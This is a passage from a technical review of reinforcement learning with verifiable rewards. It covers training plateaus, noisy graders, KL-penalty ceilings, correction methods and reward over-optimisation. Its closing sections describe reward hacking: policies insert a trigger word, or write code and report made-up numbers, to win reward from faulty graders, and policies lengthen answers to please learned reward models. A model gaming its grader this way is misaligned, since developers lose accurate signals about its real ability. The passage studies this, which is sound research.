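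12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A model whose only mistake is counting (0, 0) twice answers 118, and a pass/fail grader gives it zero, the same score as a nonsensical answer.

For the dense reward, Clay and colleagues had a language model look for five valid steps of the solution and award more for later ones. They tried both rewards on three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model: one unmodified, one already trained on the correct answer, and one trained to make that answer less likely. The table shows how often each version solved the problem in 128 attempts.

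| Starting model | Before | After pass/fail reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Practised the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pass/fail grader only had to compare a number with 117, so grading errors can't explain why the unmodified model levelled off near 10%. The dense reward was no more accurate about the final answer, but it helped because it distinguished a nearly complete solution from a hopeless one. The pass/fail reward was therefore limiting the model even though its grades were correct.

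Clay and colleagues take the result as evidence against Yue and colleagues, because reinforcement learning taught the model something it had almost never done. But 3.9% of 128 attempts is five correct answers, so the base model's pass@128 on this problem was already close to 100%. The model with the suppressed answer is the stricter test, and it never recovered, although its average dense reward rose to about 0.6. The unmodified model did combine partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference solution, which is some evidence of novelty. The experiment shows most clearly that partial credit can make a rare success reliable when pass/fail marks can't.

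The result also comes from only one problem, used for both training and testing, and the judge had the solution in advance. A judge of intermediate steps would make mistakes on problems without a known solution.

A second task shows how a dense reward can be less accurate than a pass/fail one. The model had to produce a particular film quote, and the dense reward depended on how many single-character changes would turn its output into the quote. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 0.5% to 10% with the pass/fail reward and to nearly 50% with the dense reward. But for a version that had already practised the quote, the dense reward worked worse than the pass/fail one. Clay and colleagues think this is because a near miss earned almost as much reward as the exact quote.

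The quote task also shows that a flat stretch can be mistaken for a ceiling. A seven-billion-parameter model that started at a 3.5% success rate made no progress for about 40 steps with pass/fail scoring, then climbed to 99.9%. The AIME run started at about the same rate but stalled near 10%, so the initial success rate alone doesn't predict the outcome.

Scores can also rise when the reward carries no information. Clay and colleagues trained models using random numbers between 0 and 1 as rewards. A Qwen model specialised in maths improved on maths tests after training on only 100 maths prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one test and got worse on another. OLMo 3, which lacks the same specialisation in maths, fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K after training with random rewards on 100 maths prompts. Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards on a narrow set of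 prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to answer, which helps only if those answers are mostly right. An experiment meant to show that a new reward raised a plateau should therefore include a run with an uninformative reward.

### New tasks for a saturated model

ProRL-1.5B-v2 had stopped improving on a large and varied dataset, which made it a good test of whether the model or the tasks were limiting improvement. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) continued training it on 400 new environments. Each environment consists of a program that generates problems of a chosen difficulty and another that checks the answers. In the sorting environment, for example, the model must sort a list of numbers without running code, and longer lists are harder.

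Each environment adapts its difficulty to the model, starting with its easiest problems. Once the model gets at least 90% of the rollouts right at the current top level, the environment adds a harder level. After the range of levels reaches a set width, the environment also drops the easiest level.

The new environments raised the average score on six maths, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing on the old dataset raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. The new environments gave more than 20 times as much improvement per GPU-hour, so a model that had levelled off on one set of tasks could still learn from another.

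The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Zeng and colleagues used a checkpoint from other researchers for the continued training, so the two runs may differ in more than their tasks. The graders also differed, and some of the gain could come from more accurate grading, since a program that checks whether a list is in order is probably more reliable than an answer key for varied maths and science problems. The training also stopped after about 1,100 GPU-hours, so it is unclear how much higher the score would have gone.

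In other experiments in the same paper, Zeng and colleagues isolated the effect of task difficulty. They trained a seven-billion-parameter base model on sorting, and again on multiplication, with the same type of exact checker throughout. When they fixed the difficulty at the two easiest levels, the share of prompts with mixed marks eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. When they spread the problems evenly over about 100 levels, some prompts remained useful, but most were too hard and learning was inefficient. Adaptive difficulty kept the share of useful prompts highest.

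The variety of tasks also mattered. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and then 256 environments, and every model's scores on 50 unseen environments kept improving. A single environment can generate as many problems as needed, so more problems of the same kind could not replace new kinds. This fits reasonably well with Tan and colleagues' finding that repeating maths problems up to 25 times did little harm. The number of distinct problems may matter less than having several kinds at a suitable difficulty.

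Difficulty depends on the length limit as well as on the problem. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, express this as

ξ = H / E[T]

where H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and E[T] is the average number that the starting model needs to reach its first correct solution. If ξ is close to zero, the model almost always runs out of space and successes are too rare to learn from. If ξ is very large, it nearly always succeeds and each round of training adds little. In their experiments, learning was most efficient with ξ between 1.5 and 2. A model that needs 8,000 tokens on average should then have a limit of 12,000 to 16,000.

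As the model improves, it needs fewer tokens, so ξ rises, which is another reason a fixed set of problems becomes less useful. Conversely, a higher length limit can make some previously hopeless problems useful, which might partly explain why longer answers raised the ScaleRL ceiling. The theory assumes error-free rewards and leaves out problems the model never solves, so the plateaus it describes would occur even with a perfect grader.

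### More attempts at each problem

*BroRL* (Hu et al., 2025), by some of the researchers behind ProRL-1.5B-v2, instead explores more widely by drawing more rollouts for each prompt. When successes are rare, a larger group of rollouts is much more likely to contain one. If the policy solves a problem 0.5% of the time, a group of 8 rollouts contains a success about 4% of the time, a group of 16 about 8%, and a group of 512 about 92%.

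But the extra attempts take compute. At a success rate of 0.5%, 512 rollouts contain between two and three successes on average, whether they all go to one problem or to 64 problems with 8 attempts each. Larger groups make it more likely that a particular hard problem will provide a training signal, but they concentrate the same number of successes on fewer problems. That may be why Khatri and colleagues saw little difference when they changed the number of attempts per problem but kept the total batch the same. Larger groups should help most when the supply of problems is limited, or when the developer is willing to run more rollouts overall.

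### The noise floor

Washbourne and colleagues give a developer's view of how these causes interact. Their model, ZAYA1-8B, went through four stages of reinforcement learning, including one with the 400 RLVE environments. They could usually trace a plateau to one of three causes:

- The prompts had become too easy.
- The prompts were effectively impossible within the limits on rollouts.
- A fault in the grader or the data made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

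Between major stages, they tested the current policy on the prompts and removed those it solved too often. They think the grader matters more as the model improves, because small grading errors make up a growing share of the remaining training signal, until learning "plateaus at a noise floor".

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a grader randomly rejects 2% of right answers, and the policy makes 16 attempts at each prompt. Even if all 16 answers are right, the grader has about a 28% chance of rejecting at least one, which makes the group look mixed. If the policy has mastered 95% of the prompts and gets mixed results on the other 5%, about 26% of all groups look mixed only because of grading errors. A training method that discards groups with identical marks, as ZAYA1-8B's did, would then fill more than four-fifths of each batch with these falsely mixed groups.

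Washbourne and colleagues did not test their explanation with controlled experiments. They report the improvement from the whole sequence of stages, such as a rise from 68.3% to 89.1% on the 2026 AIME, but they didn't remove stages or repair graders one at a time. Their three causes also don't explain every plateau they saw. Elsewhere in the report, they attribute some plateaus to the kind of numerical mismatch that Khatri and colleagues reduced with higher precision.

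If they are right about the noise floor, harder prompts could raise a plateau that grading errors helped cause. In the calculation above, replacing half of the mastered prompts with problems of suitable difficulty would cut the share of misleading groups from 26% to 13% and raise the share of useful groups from 5% to more than 50%, with the same grader. A jump after a change of tasks, like the one in RLVE, therefore doesn't rule out harm from grading errors.

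## Do random grading errors lower the final level or only slow learning?

Washbourne and colleagues suspect that small grading errors can eventually stop a model from improving. Rad and colleagues predict that random errors only slow learning, a result they call "rate, not fate". In their theory, training with any grader that is better than chance leads to the same final accuracy as training with a perfect one. But adding a KL penalty changes this result, and real training runs stop long before they reach the limit the theory describes.

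### Why a noisy grader can still lead to perfect answers

Let p be the probability that the policy gets a particular problem wrong. The expected reward is the average mark for right and wrong answers, weighted by how often each occurs:

q = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p × FPR = (1 − FNR) − Jp

Each mark is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of the marks is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group of rollouts, GRPO's average advantages are

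- Jp / σ(p) for right answers
- −J(1 − p) / σ(p) for wrong answers

The gap between them is J / σ(p).

The next step is to turn this gap into a speed. Rad and colleagues describe the policy by the log-odds of a wrong answer, z = log(p / (1 − p)). The average push on z is −p(1 − p) × J / σ(p), which is small if the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, because it then has few answers of the other kind to compare. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two and adding the learning rate η gives

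dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

Apart from J, everything that multiplies −η is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J > 0, p keeps falling towards 0, and accuracy approaches 100% at any level of noise.
- If J = 0, p does not change on average, although the luck of the draw in small groups can still move it up or down.
- If J < 0, p rises towards 1, and training destroys whatever ability the policy had.

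The derivation assumes large groups, small update steps, no KL penalty and purely random errors. It also treats each problem separately, so it doesn't describe how training on one problem helps with another.

Rad and colleagues extend this analysis to problems with several right and several wrong answers. The sign of J still determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, the right answer that was most common at the start displaces the other right answers, while the remaining wrong answers become more equal in probability. Wrong answers disappear more slowly when the policy's mistakes are spread over many different ones.

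### When a slowdown looks like a ceiling

With a perfect grader, σ(p) is √(p(1 − p)), so random errors multiply the learning speed by

J√(p(1 − p)) / σ(p)

The table applies this to a grader with FPR = FNR = 0.2, so J = 0.6. The last column comes from integrating the equation for p, starting at 50% accuracy.

| Accuracy | Speed compared with a perfect grader | Training needed to get there |
|---|---|---|
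| 50% | 0.60 | – |
| 95% | 0.31 | 2.3 times as much |
| 99% | 0.15 | 3.8 times as much |

When the policy trained with the perfect grader reaches 99%, the one trained with the noisy grader is at about 95%. Training the second policy for twice as long brings it to about 98%. On a plot, the noisy run would seem to have levelled off a few points below the clean one, even though both are approaching 100%.

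Rad and colleagues say that training with a grader of J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with an error-free one. (Their equation 9 inverts the speed ratio, but their text is right.) When the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates are equal, this is correct for a policy at 50% accuracy, but it underestimates the delay as accuracy rises. The extra delay comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the marks, which normally magnifies the few failures of a policy that is nearly always right. If the grader rejects 20% of right answers, the marks keep varying however good the policy gets, so the real failures lose most of that magnification.

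Late in training, the error rate p therefore falls in proportion to 1/t if there are any false negatives, and in proportion to 1/t² if there are none. Cutting p to a tenth takes ten times as much training with false negatives and about 3.2 times as much without them. In the ScaleRL formula, the gap to the ceiling A eventually shrinks as 1/C^B, so for a single problem, false negatives would lower B from 2 to 1 and leave A unchanged. An average over problems of different difficulty need not follow either law. Someone fitting the formula to a short, noisy run could easily mistake a small B for a low A.

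### How a KL penalty turns noise into a real ceiling

A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. Random grading errors weaken only the push, so training settles at a lower accuracy.

The simplest case leaves out GRPO's normalisation and maximises the expected mark minus β times the KL divergence. As in the drawer example, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is now the answer's average mark. Right answers average J more than wrong ones, so

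final odds of a right answer = starting odds × e^(J/β)

A starting accuracy of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. If β = 0.2, a perfect grader multiplies these odds by e⁵ ≈ 148, which gives a final accuracy of 98%. A grader with J = 0.5 multiplies them by e^2.5 ≈ 12, which gives 84%. More training cannot close this gap, but a better grader would, so the 84% is a reward-limited ceiling caused by purely random errors. Halving β would also raise the final accuracy to 98%, because the multiplier depends only on J/β.

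Rad and colleagues derive a different balance for GRPO, in which

log final odds = log starting odds + (ηC/β) × (J / σ(p)) × p(1 − p)

where p is the error rate at the balance point and C is a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on how the policy spreads its right and wrong answers. The factor p(1 − p) makes the reward's push fade as accuracy rises, so the same nominal strength gives a lower limit. The table sets ηC/β to 5, to match 1/β in the simple case, and uses equal false positive and false negative rates.

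| | J = 1 | J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 98% | 84% |
| GRPO balance | 78% | 59% |
| GRPO balance, penalty ten times weaker | 99% | 93% |

The exact values depend on the choice of 5, but in both versions a better grader raises the limit, and if J is positive, the limit approaches 100% as the penalty approaches zero. If J = 0, the policy stays where it started. If J is negative, the policy gets worse, but the penalty stops it from collapsing completely. The "Rate, not fate" result therefore applies to training without a KL penalty.

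### Flipping marks on purpose

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated unit-test results as the correct grades and randomly changed some of them. They used groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| FPR | FNR | J | Accuracy after training |
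|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed with the sign of J, as predicted. The results are much weaker evidence about the final level, because all the runs with a positive J were still improving when training stopped. The lower scores could reflect slower learning, a lower ceiling or both. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would end.

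The two runs with J = 0.3 also show that J doesn't determine the speed on its own. The run with only false negatives gained 3.2 points, and the one with only false positives gained 1.8. Rad and colleagues connect this to the 1/t and 1/t² laws, but those laws predict the opposite order, because the run without false negatives should do better late in training. The speed formula gives a better explanation. These are the speeds it predicts, compared with a perfect grader:

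| Accuracy | FNR = 0.7, FPR = 0 | FPR = 0.7, FNR = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.54 |

False positives obscure the few real successes when most answers are wrong, while false negatives obscure the few real failures when most are right. The model began at 12.8%, where false positives should do more damage, as they did in the robot experiments of Lin and colleagues, in which success was also rare. False negatives should do more damage to a policy that is already good. The formula probably exaggerates the difference, though, because a group of only eight answers often contains no accepted answer.

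In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested much heavier noise on maths. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems using PPO without a KL penalty. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the pass/fail marks of every rollout. On MATH-500, the model started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean marks. With marks reversed on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), it still peaked at 72.02%. At 50% (J = 0), training collapsed.

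Another experiment in the same paper suggests that much of the climb in accuracy from 5% needed no information about correctness. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking the answer. MATH-500 accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the responses became so long that they hit the length limit. Accurate grading therefore raised the peak by only about 5.6 points over the phrase reward, and the noisy run lost 3.8 of those points. This comparison is rough, since the phrase reward encourages a particular style and all three figures are peaks, but it suggests that the test had little room to show damage from bad grading.

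The noisy run could also have fallen short because it was learning more slowly. Lv and colleagues show only the first 150 steps because performance had levelled off by then, but at J = 0.2 the remaining improvement might be too slow to see in that time.

### Reversing whole groups or single answers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters how the errors are grouped. They trained on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset and validated on 90 others. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed, minus 0.25 if the response contains no code block. In some runs they reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts, and in others they reversed the results of single rollouts or single tests. They drew new random errors each time a problem came up.

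With whole-group errors, Qwen3 8B's average score over two late checkpoints stayed within one point of its clean-reward score of 0.890 at error rates from 5% to 20%. It was about two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40% and above. These figures come from three to six runs per setting, and the uncertainty is wider than the differences. At 20% errors, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues therefore don't claim that noise below some threshold is harmless.

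At the same error rate, errors in single rollouts did more damage. The table shows the best validation scores with 10% errors. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

| Which results they reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests, whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, single rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
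| Single test, single rollout | 0.854 | 0.875 |

All four kinds of error have the same effect on the average reward, so the difference must come from how GRPO compares answers within a group. Reversing every mark in a group exactly reverses its advantages. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is J = 1 − 2e times the clean one. At e = 0.1, learning should run at 0.8 of the clean speed throughout training, including near the end. A group with only right answers still gets identical marks, so the error has no effect on it.

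Errors in single rollouts do affect such groups, because they create false differences between right answers, as in the noise-floor calculation. By Rad and colleagues' formula, a 10% rate of these errors slows learning to about half its error-free speed at 95% accuracy, and to about a quarter at 99%. The formula is for pass/fail marks, so it applies only roughly to a reward based on three tests, but it predicts the right order.

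These results seem to contradict Lv and colleagues, who reversed the grades for whole questions because they thought errors in single outputs would only slow convergence and barely affect final performance. Both could be right, because a model that learns at half speed near the end will score lower after any fixed amount of training. Neither paper shows what would happen with much longer training.

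Heavy noise also did less damage when the model got more attempts at each problem. With 40% whole-group errors, Qwen3 8B solved 75.6% of problems in one attempt, compared with 81.4% for the clean model. Given 16 attempts, the two were level. Some of the improvement in these runs may come from better formatting, because the deduction for a missing code block stayed accurate even when the test results were pure noise.

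### Why some studies find large losses

El Mansouri and colleagues report much greater damage in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, independent random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in their experiments, depending strongly on the model. Their training used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, but omitted clipping, GRPO's usual cut-off for tokens whose probability has moved too far. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy run's score by about six points.

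Each of these choices could make grading errors lower the final score instead of only slowing learning. With a fixed budget, slower learning means a lower score at the end. The KL penalty adds a real ceiling that depends on J. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, clipping makes no difference when update steps are small enough, but steps in practice can be large, and a few wrong marks may then push the policy far in the wrong direction. Part of the damage may therefore come from instability, in addition to slow learning and a lower ceiling. Gupta and Joshi don't break down the 30.7 points, so it's unclear how much each cause contributed.

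The effect of grading errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 30% of the questions, even though J was still 0.4. The model had also done badly with clean marks. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the same model. Its clean run peaked at 0.658 and fell to 0.505 by the end, while 10% whole-group errors hardly changed the peak. If a model is barely stable with perfect rewards, noise may set off a collapse that the theory doesn't include.

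Noise can also damage skills outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments for *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training on maths with uncorrected noise. Slower learning on maths would not explain that drop.

Results from artificial errors also carry over only partly to real graders. Plesner and colleagues compared two language models of different sizes as graders, each predicting whether each unit test would pass. With the larger grader, the oracle score ended at 0.869, close to the clean run's 0.884. With the smaller one, the oracle score peaked early in training, then fell from 0.704 to 0.652 while the scores the grader gave kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller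 one made more false positives relative to its correct approvals. The decline suggests repeated errors, which the theory of random noise leaves out. Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each grader, and the graders differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number.

Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to put precision first, by making sure that accepted answers are correct. In the revised paper, Plesner and colleagues say their experiments can't support a general preference for precision. They tested unequal error rates by applying false positives and false negatives to whole groups, and in that design, swapping the two rates doesn't change the distribution of advantages.

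### Correcting the update for known error rates

Cai and colleagues describe two ways a training program can take the grader's mistakes into account if the developer knows how often each kind occurs.

The *backward correction* replaces each mark with an estimate of the true reward:

corrected reward = (mark − FPR) / J

The corrected reward averages 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but computing it requires both error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model used by El Mansouri and colleagues, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones on a calibration set, so J is 1 − 0.020 − 0.392 = 0.588. An accepted answer then gets a corrected reward of about 1.67 and a rejected one about −0.03. When J is close to zero, dividing by it makes the corrected rewards huge and the updates erratic.

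The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate. It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1, or 0.392 and −0.608 in the same example. The average weight is then zero for right answers and −J for wrong ones. The expected update therefore points in the same direction as with a perfect grader but is J times as large. Cai and colleagues found this correction more stable under heavy noise.

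Developers can estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to a second grader. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the second grader checks 60 of the rejected answers and finds that 6 are correct. This implies that the checker wrongly rejected about 60 of the 460 correct answers, a false negative rate of 13%. The estimate assumes that the second grader is right and that the rule-based checker accepts almost no wrong answers.

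Both corrections subtract a constant from the mark, and the backward one also divides by another constant. GRPO's normalisation would cancel these changes, so Cai and colleagues apply the corrections after that step. Subtracting a constant also doesn't change the average direction of an update, so without normalisation, the average update points the right way even if random errors are left uncorrected. The benefits of the corrections must come from other changes, such as less erratic updates, a different balance between problems, or a stronger reward relative to the KL penalty. Some of the improvement over ordinary GRPO might therefore be possible without knowing the error rates.

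The two corrections should also differ when training includes a KL penalty. The backward correction restores the reward gradient to its full size, so in the simple case above it would raise the limit from 84% back to 98%. The forward correction leaves the gradient scaled by J, so with the same penalty the limit would stay at 84%.

In the figures Gupta and Joshi collected, the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. The gains were smaller with real graders. Cai and colleagues improved on a rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points, and El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on maths with reward models whose error rates they measured on labelled examples. Both methods assume that a grader's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct. When the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, the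 forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

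## When do grading errors cap or reverse true performance?

Many graders repeat their errors. A program that compares strings, for example, gives the same answer the same mark every time, so if it accepts a wrong answer once, the policy can keep collecting reward for that mistake. The theory of random errors assumes instead that errors are independent each time an answer is marked, so a wrong answer accepted once will probably be rejected the next time.

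Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 7 wrong ones. Someone who keeps only the accepted answers gets 27/34, or 79%, correct. The value of a second round of grading depends on whether the errors repeat:

- If the grader draws new verdicts, it accepts 90% of the 27 right answers and 10% of the 7 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 97%, and a third round would bring it to 99.7%.
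- If the same answer always gets the same verdict, the grader accepts all 34 answers again, and accuracy stays at 79%.

J is 0.8 in the first round either way, so J alone can't tell a developer which case applies.

The same contrast appears in the KL-penalty formula from earlier, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). With new verdicts, right answers average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so the share of wrong answers falls toward zero as the penalty β shrinks. With fixed verdicts, all 34 accepted answers have an average mark of 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. The rejected answers disappear as β shrinks, but the mix of 27 right and 7 wrong among the accepted answers doesn't change. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any single question, the ideal policy becomes the starting model with its rejected answers removed as the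 penalty goes to zero.

A real policy could end above or below 79%. The accepted answers all earn the same reward, so without a KL penalty, the ones the policy keeps giving depend on chance and the network's existing tendencies. Training on other questions can also affect which ones it keeps giving.

### Why early results don't reveal the limit

Some graders give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. An ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted, T, against the share of wrong answers accepted, F, for every possible threshold. If the model starts with accuracy π, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

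πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

A stricter threshold lowers both T and F, so its effect on accuracy depends on the ratio T/F. If both fall to zero together, the ratio approaches s, the slope of the curve at its starting point, and accuracy approaches πs / (πs + 1 − π). With π = 0.3, the limit is 79% for a slope of 9 and 97% for a slope of 90. The limit is 100% only if the strictest threshold still accepts some right answers and no wrong ones.

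Making only a few attempts per question reveals almost nothing about this slope, because few attempts correspond to a lenient threshold, which uses the opposite end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracies observed up to any budget are compatible with final accuracies of both 0% and 100%. Even if a higher score always means a higher chance of being right, the early results are compatible with both no further improvement and perfect accuracy.

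The same thing happened with real models. Dorner and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model answer GSM8K problems and had larger models score the answers from 0 to 10. On one problem, picking the highest-scoring of n answers worked almost equally well with different graders up to n = 3, but the results diverged for larger n. On the full test set, graders with 4 and 32 billion parameters also gave the same accuracy at first, but accuracy differed noticeably as the number of attempts grew.

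These results concern filtering a fixed model's answers. Dorner and colleagues suggest the same limit might apply to reinforcement learning, but they did not train any policies to test it.

They also show that when answers are simply right or wrong, picking the highest-scoring of n answers can become less accurate as n grows only if answers with some higher score are right less often than answers with a lower one. This could happen, for example, if the top-scoring answers were right less often than those scored just below them.

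### The over-optimisation law

Learned reward models can have this weakness, because training pushes the policy towards answers unlike those the reward models learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their oracle was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers, and then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on the scores of each smaller model.

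True reward, as scored by the gold model, first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

true reward = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and the starting model's reward is zero. So d measures how far training has moved the policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the strength of a KL penalty).

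To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero:

1. The slope is α − β ln d − β.
2. It is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).
3. At that distance, α − β ln d equals β, so the peak reward is β × e^(α/β − 1).

The table shows two illustrative cases with α = 1.

| | β = 0.30 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 10.3 | 20.1 |
| True reward at the peak | 3.1 | 5.0 |
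| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 28.0 | 54.6 |

Lowering β by a sixth raises the peak by more than 60%. The formula also implies that stopping too early loses less reward than stopping too late. A policy that stops at half the best distance keeps 85% of the peak reward, while one that goes to twice the best distance keeps 61%. Performance falls once the policy passes this peak, whereas it levels off at the 79% limit above.

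Gao and colleagues found that α was the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model gave a higher and later peak. Because the policy's size and the amount of comparison data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the reward model limited the policy's best true performance.

More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes this gap. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved true reward substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not improve it at all. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but peaked at almost the same distance.

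Random noise in the scores would not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the real share of any apparent gain is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, 80% of the gain in score is real. The policy improves less than its scores do, but it never gets worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to reward models that fail on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the comparison data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops helping.

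When grading errors are random, a KL penalty creates a ceiling that would not otherwise exist, but when the reward model fails far from the starting policy, the penalty can stop the policy near the peak of true reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted only as early stopping, since true reward at any given distance from the starting policy was no higher with it than without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

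*Direct alignment algorithms* train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these algorithms, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for a peak than for the exact shape of the curve. Gao and colleagues already knew that their formula fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

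A gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It used the same architecture as the models that learned from it, and it can't reveal errors it shares with them.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Exact arithmetic avoids that problem. Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. They chose a difficulty at which both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect grader.

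The table shows the trained models' accuracy on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each. The last three graders produce systematic false positives.

| What the grader gets wrong | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
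| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers with an error below 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and the format rule mostly delayed learning. With the format rule, the model first dropped the rejected format and then learned normally. OLMo's 80.0% is harder to explain as a delay, since it is 13.5 points below the clean run. It is still consistent with the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which false negatives slow learning most when accuracy is already high, but we can't tell from 500 steps whether the gap would close.

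In the polite-word case, the model put the word before otherwise ordinary working. The grader came to accept nearly every answer, and learning stalled, as it had when the grader tolerated small errors. A longer run would not have helped, because identical marks provide no signal for updating the policy. These plateaus are therefore much stronger evidence of a reward-limited ceiling than a gap between two runs that are both still improving.

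Even so, the Qwen model trained with the polite-word grader solved 90.0% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training. The faulty grader left its ability largely intact and mainly stopped it from becoming reliable. OLMo lost more, solving 82.6% compared with 96.2% after clean training.

The programming-language rule was much more destructive because, besides inserting a word, the model began to write code for the sum. It could not run the code, and it gave a made-up number as the result. The grader rewarded the whole pattern, so the policy unlearned the working that had produced right answers.

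Delay, plateau and collapse also appeared with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Three repeats with different random seeds changed the exact scores but not the pattern.

### Which false positives cause a collapse?

Egashira and colleagues suspected that the damage depends on the behaviour that comes with a trigger. They measure this with the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from the oracle. In the earlier example with eight rollouts, the three right ones each had an advantage of +1.29 and the five wrong ones each had −0.77. A phrase that appears in two right rollouts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.60. If it appears in one right rollout and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.26.

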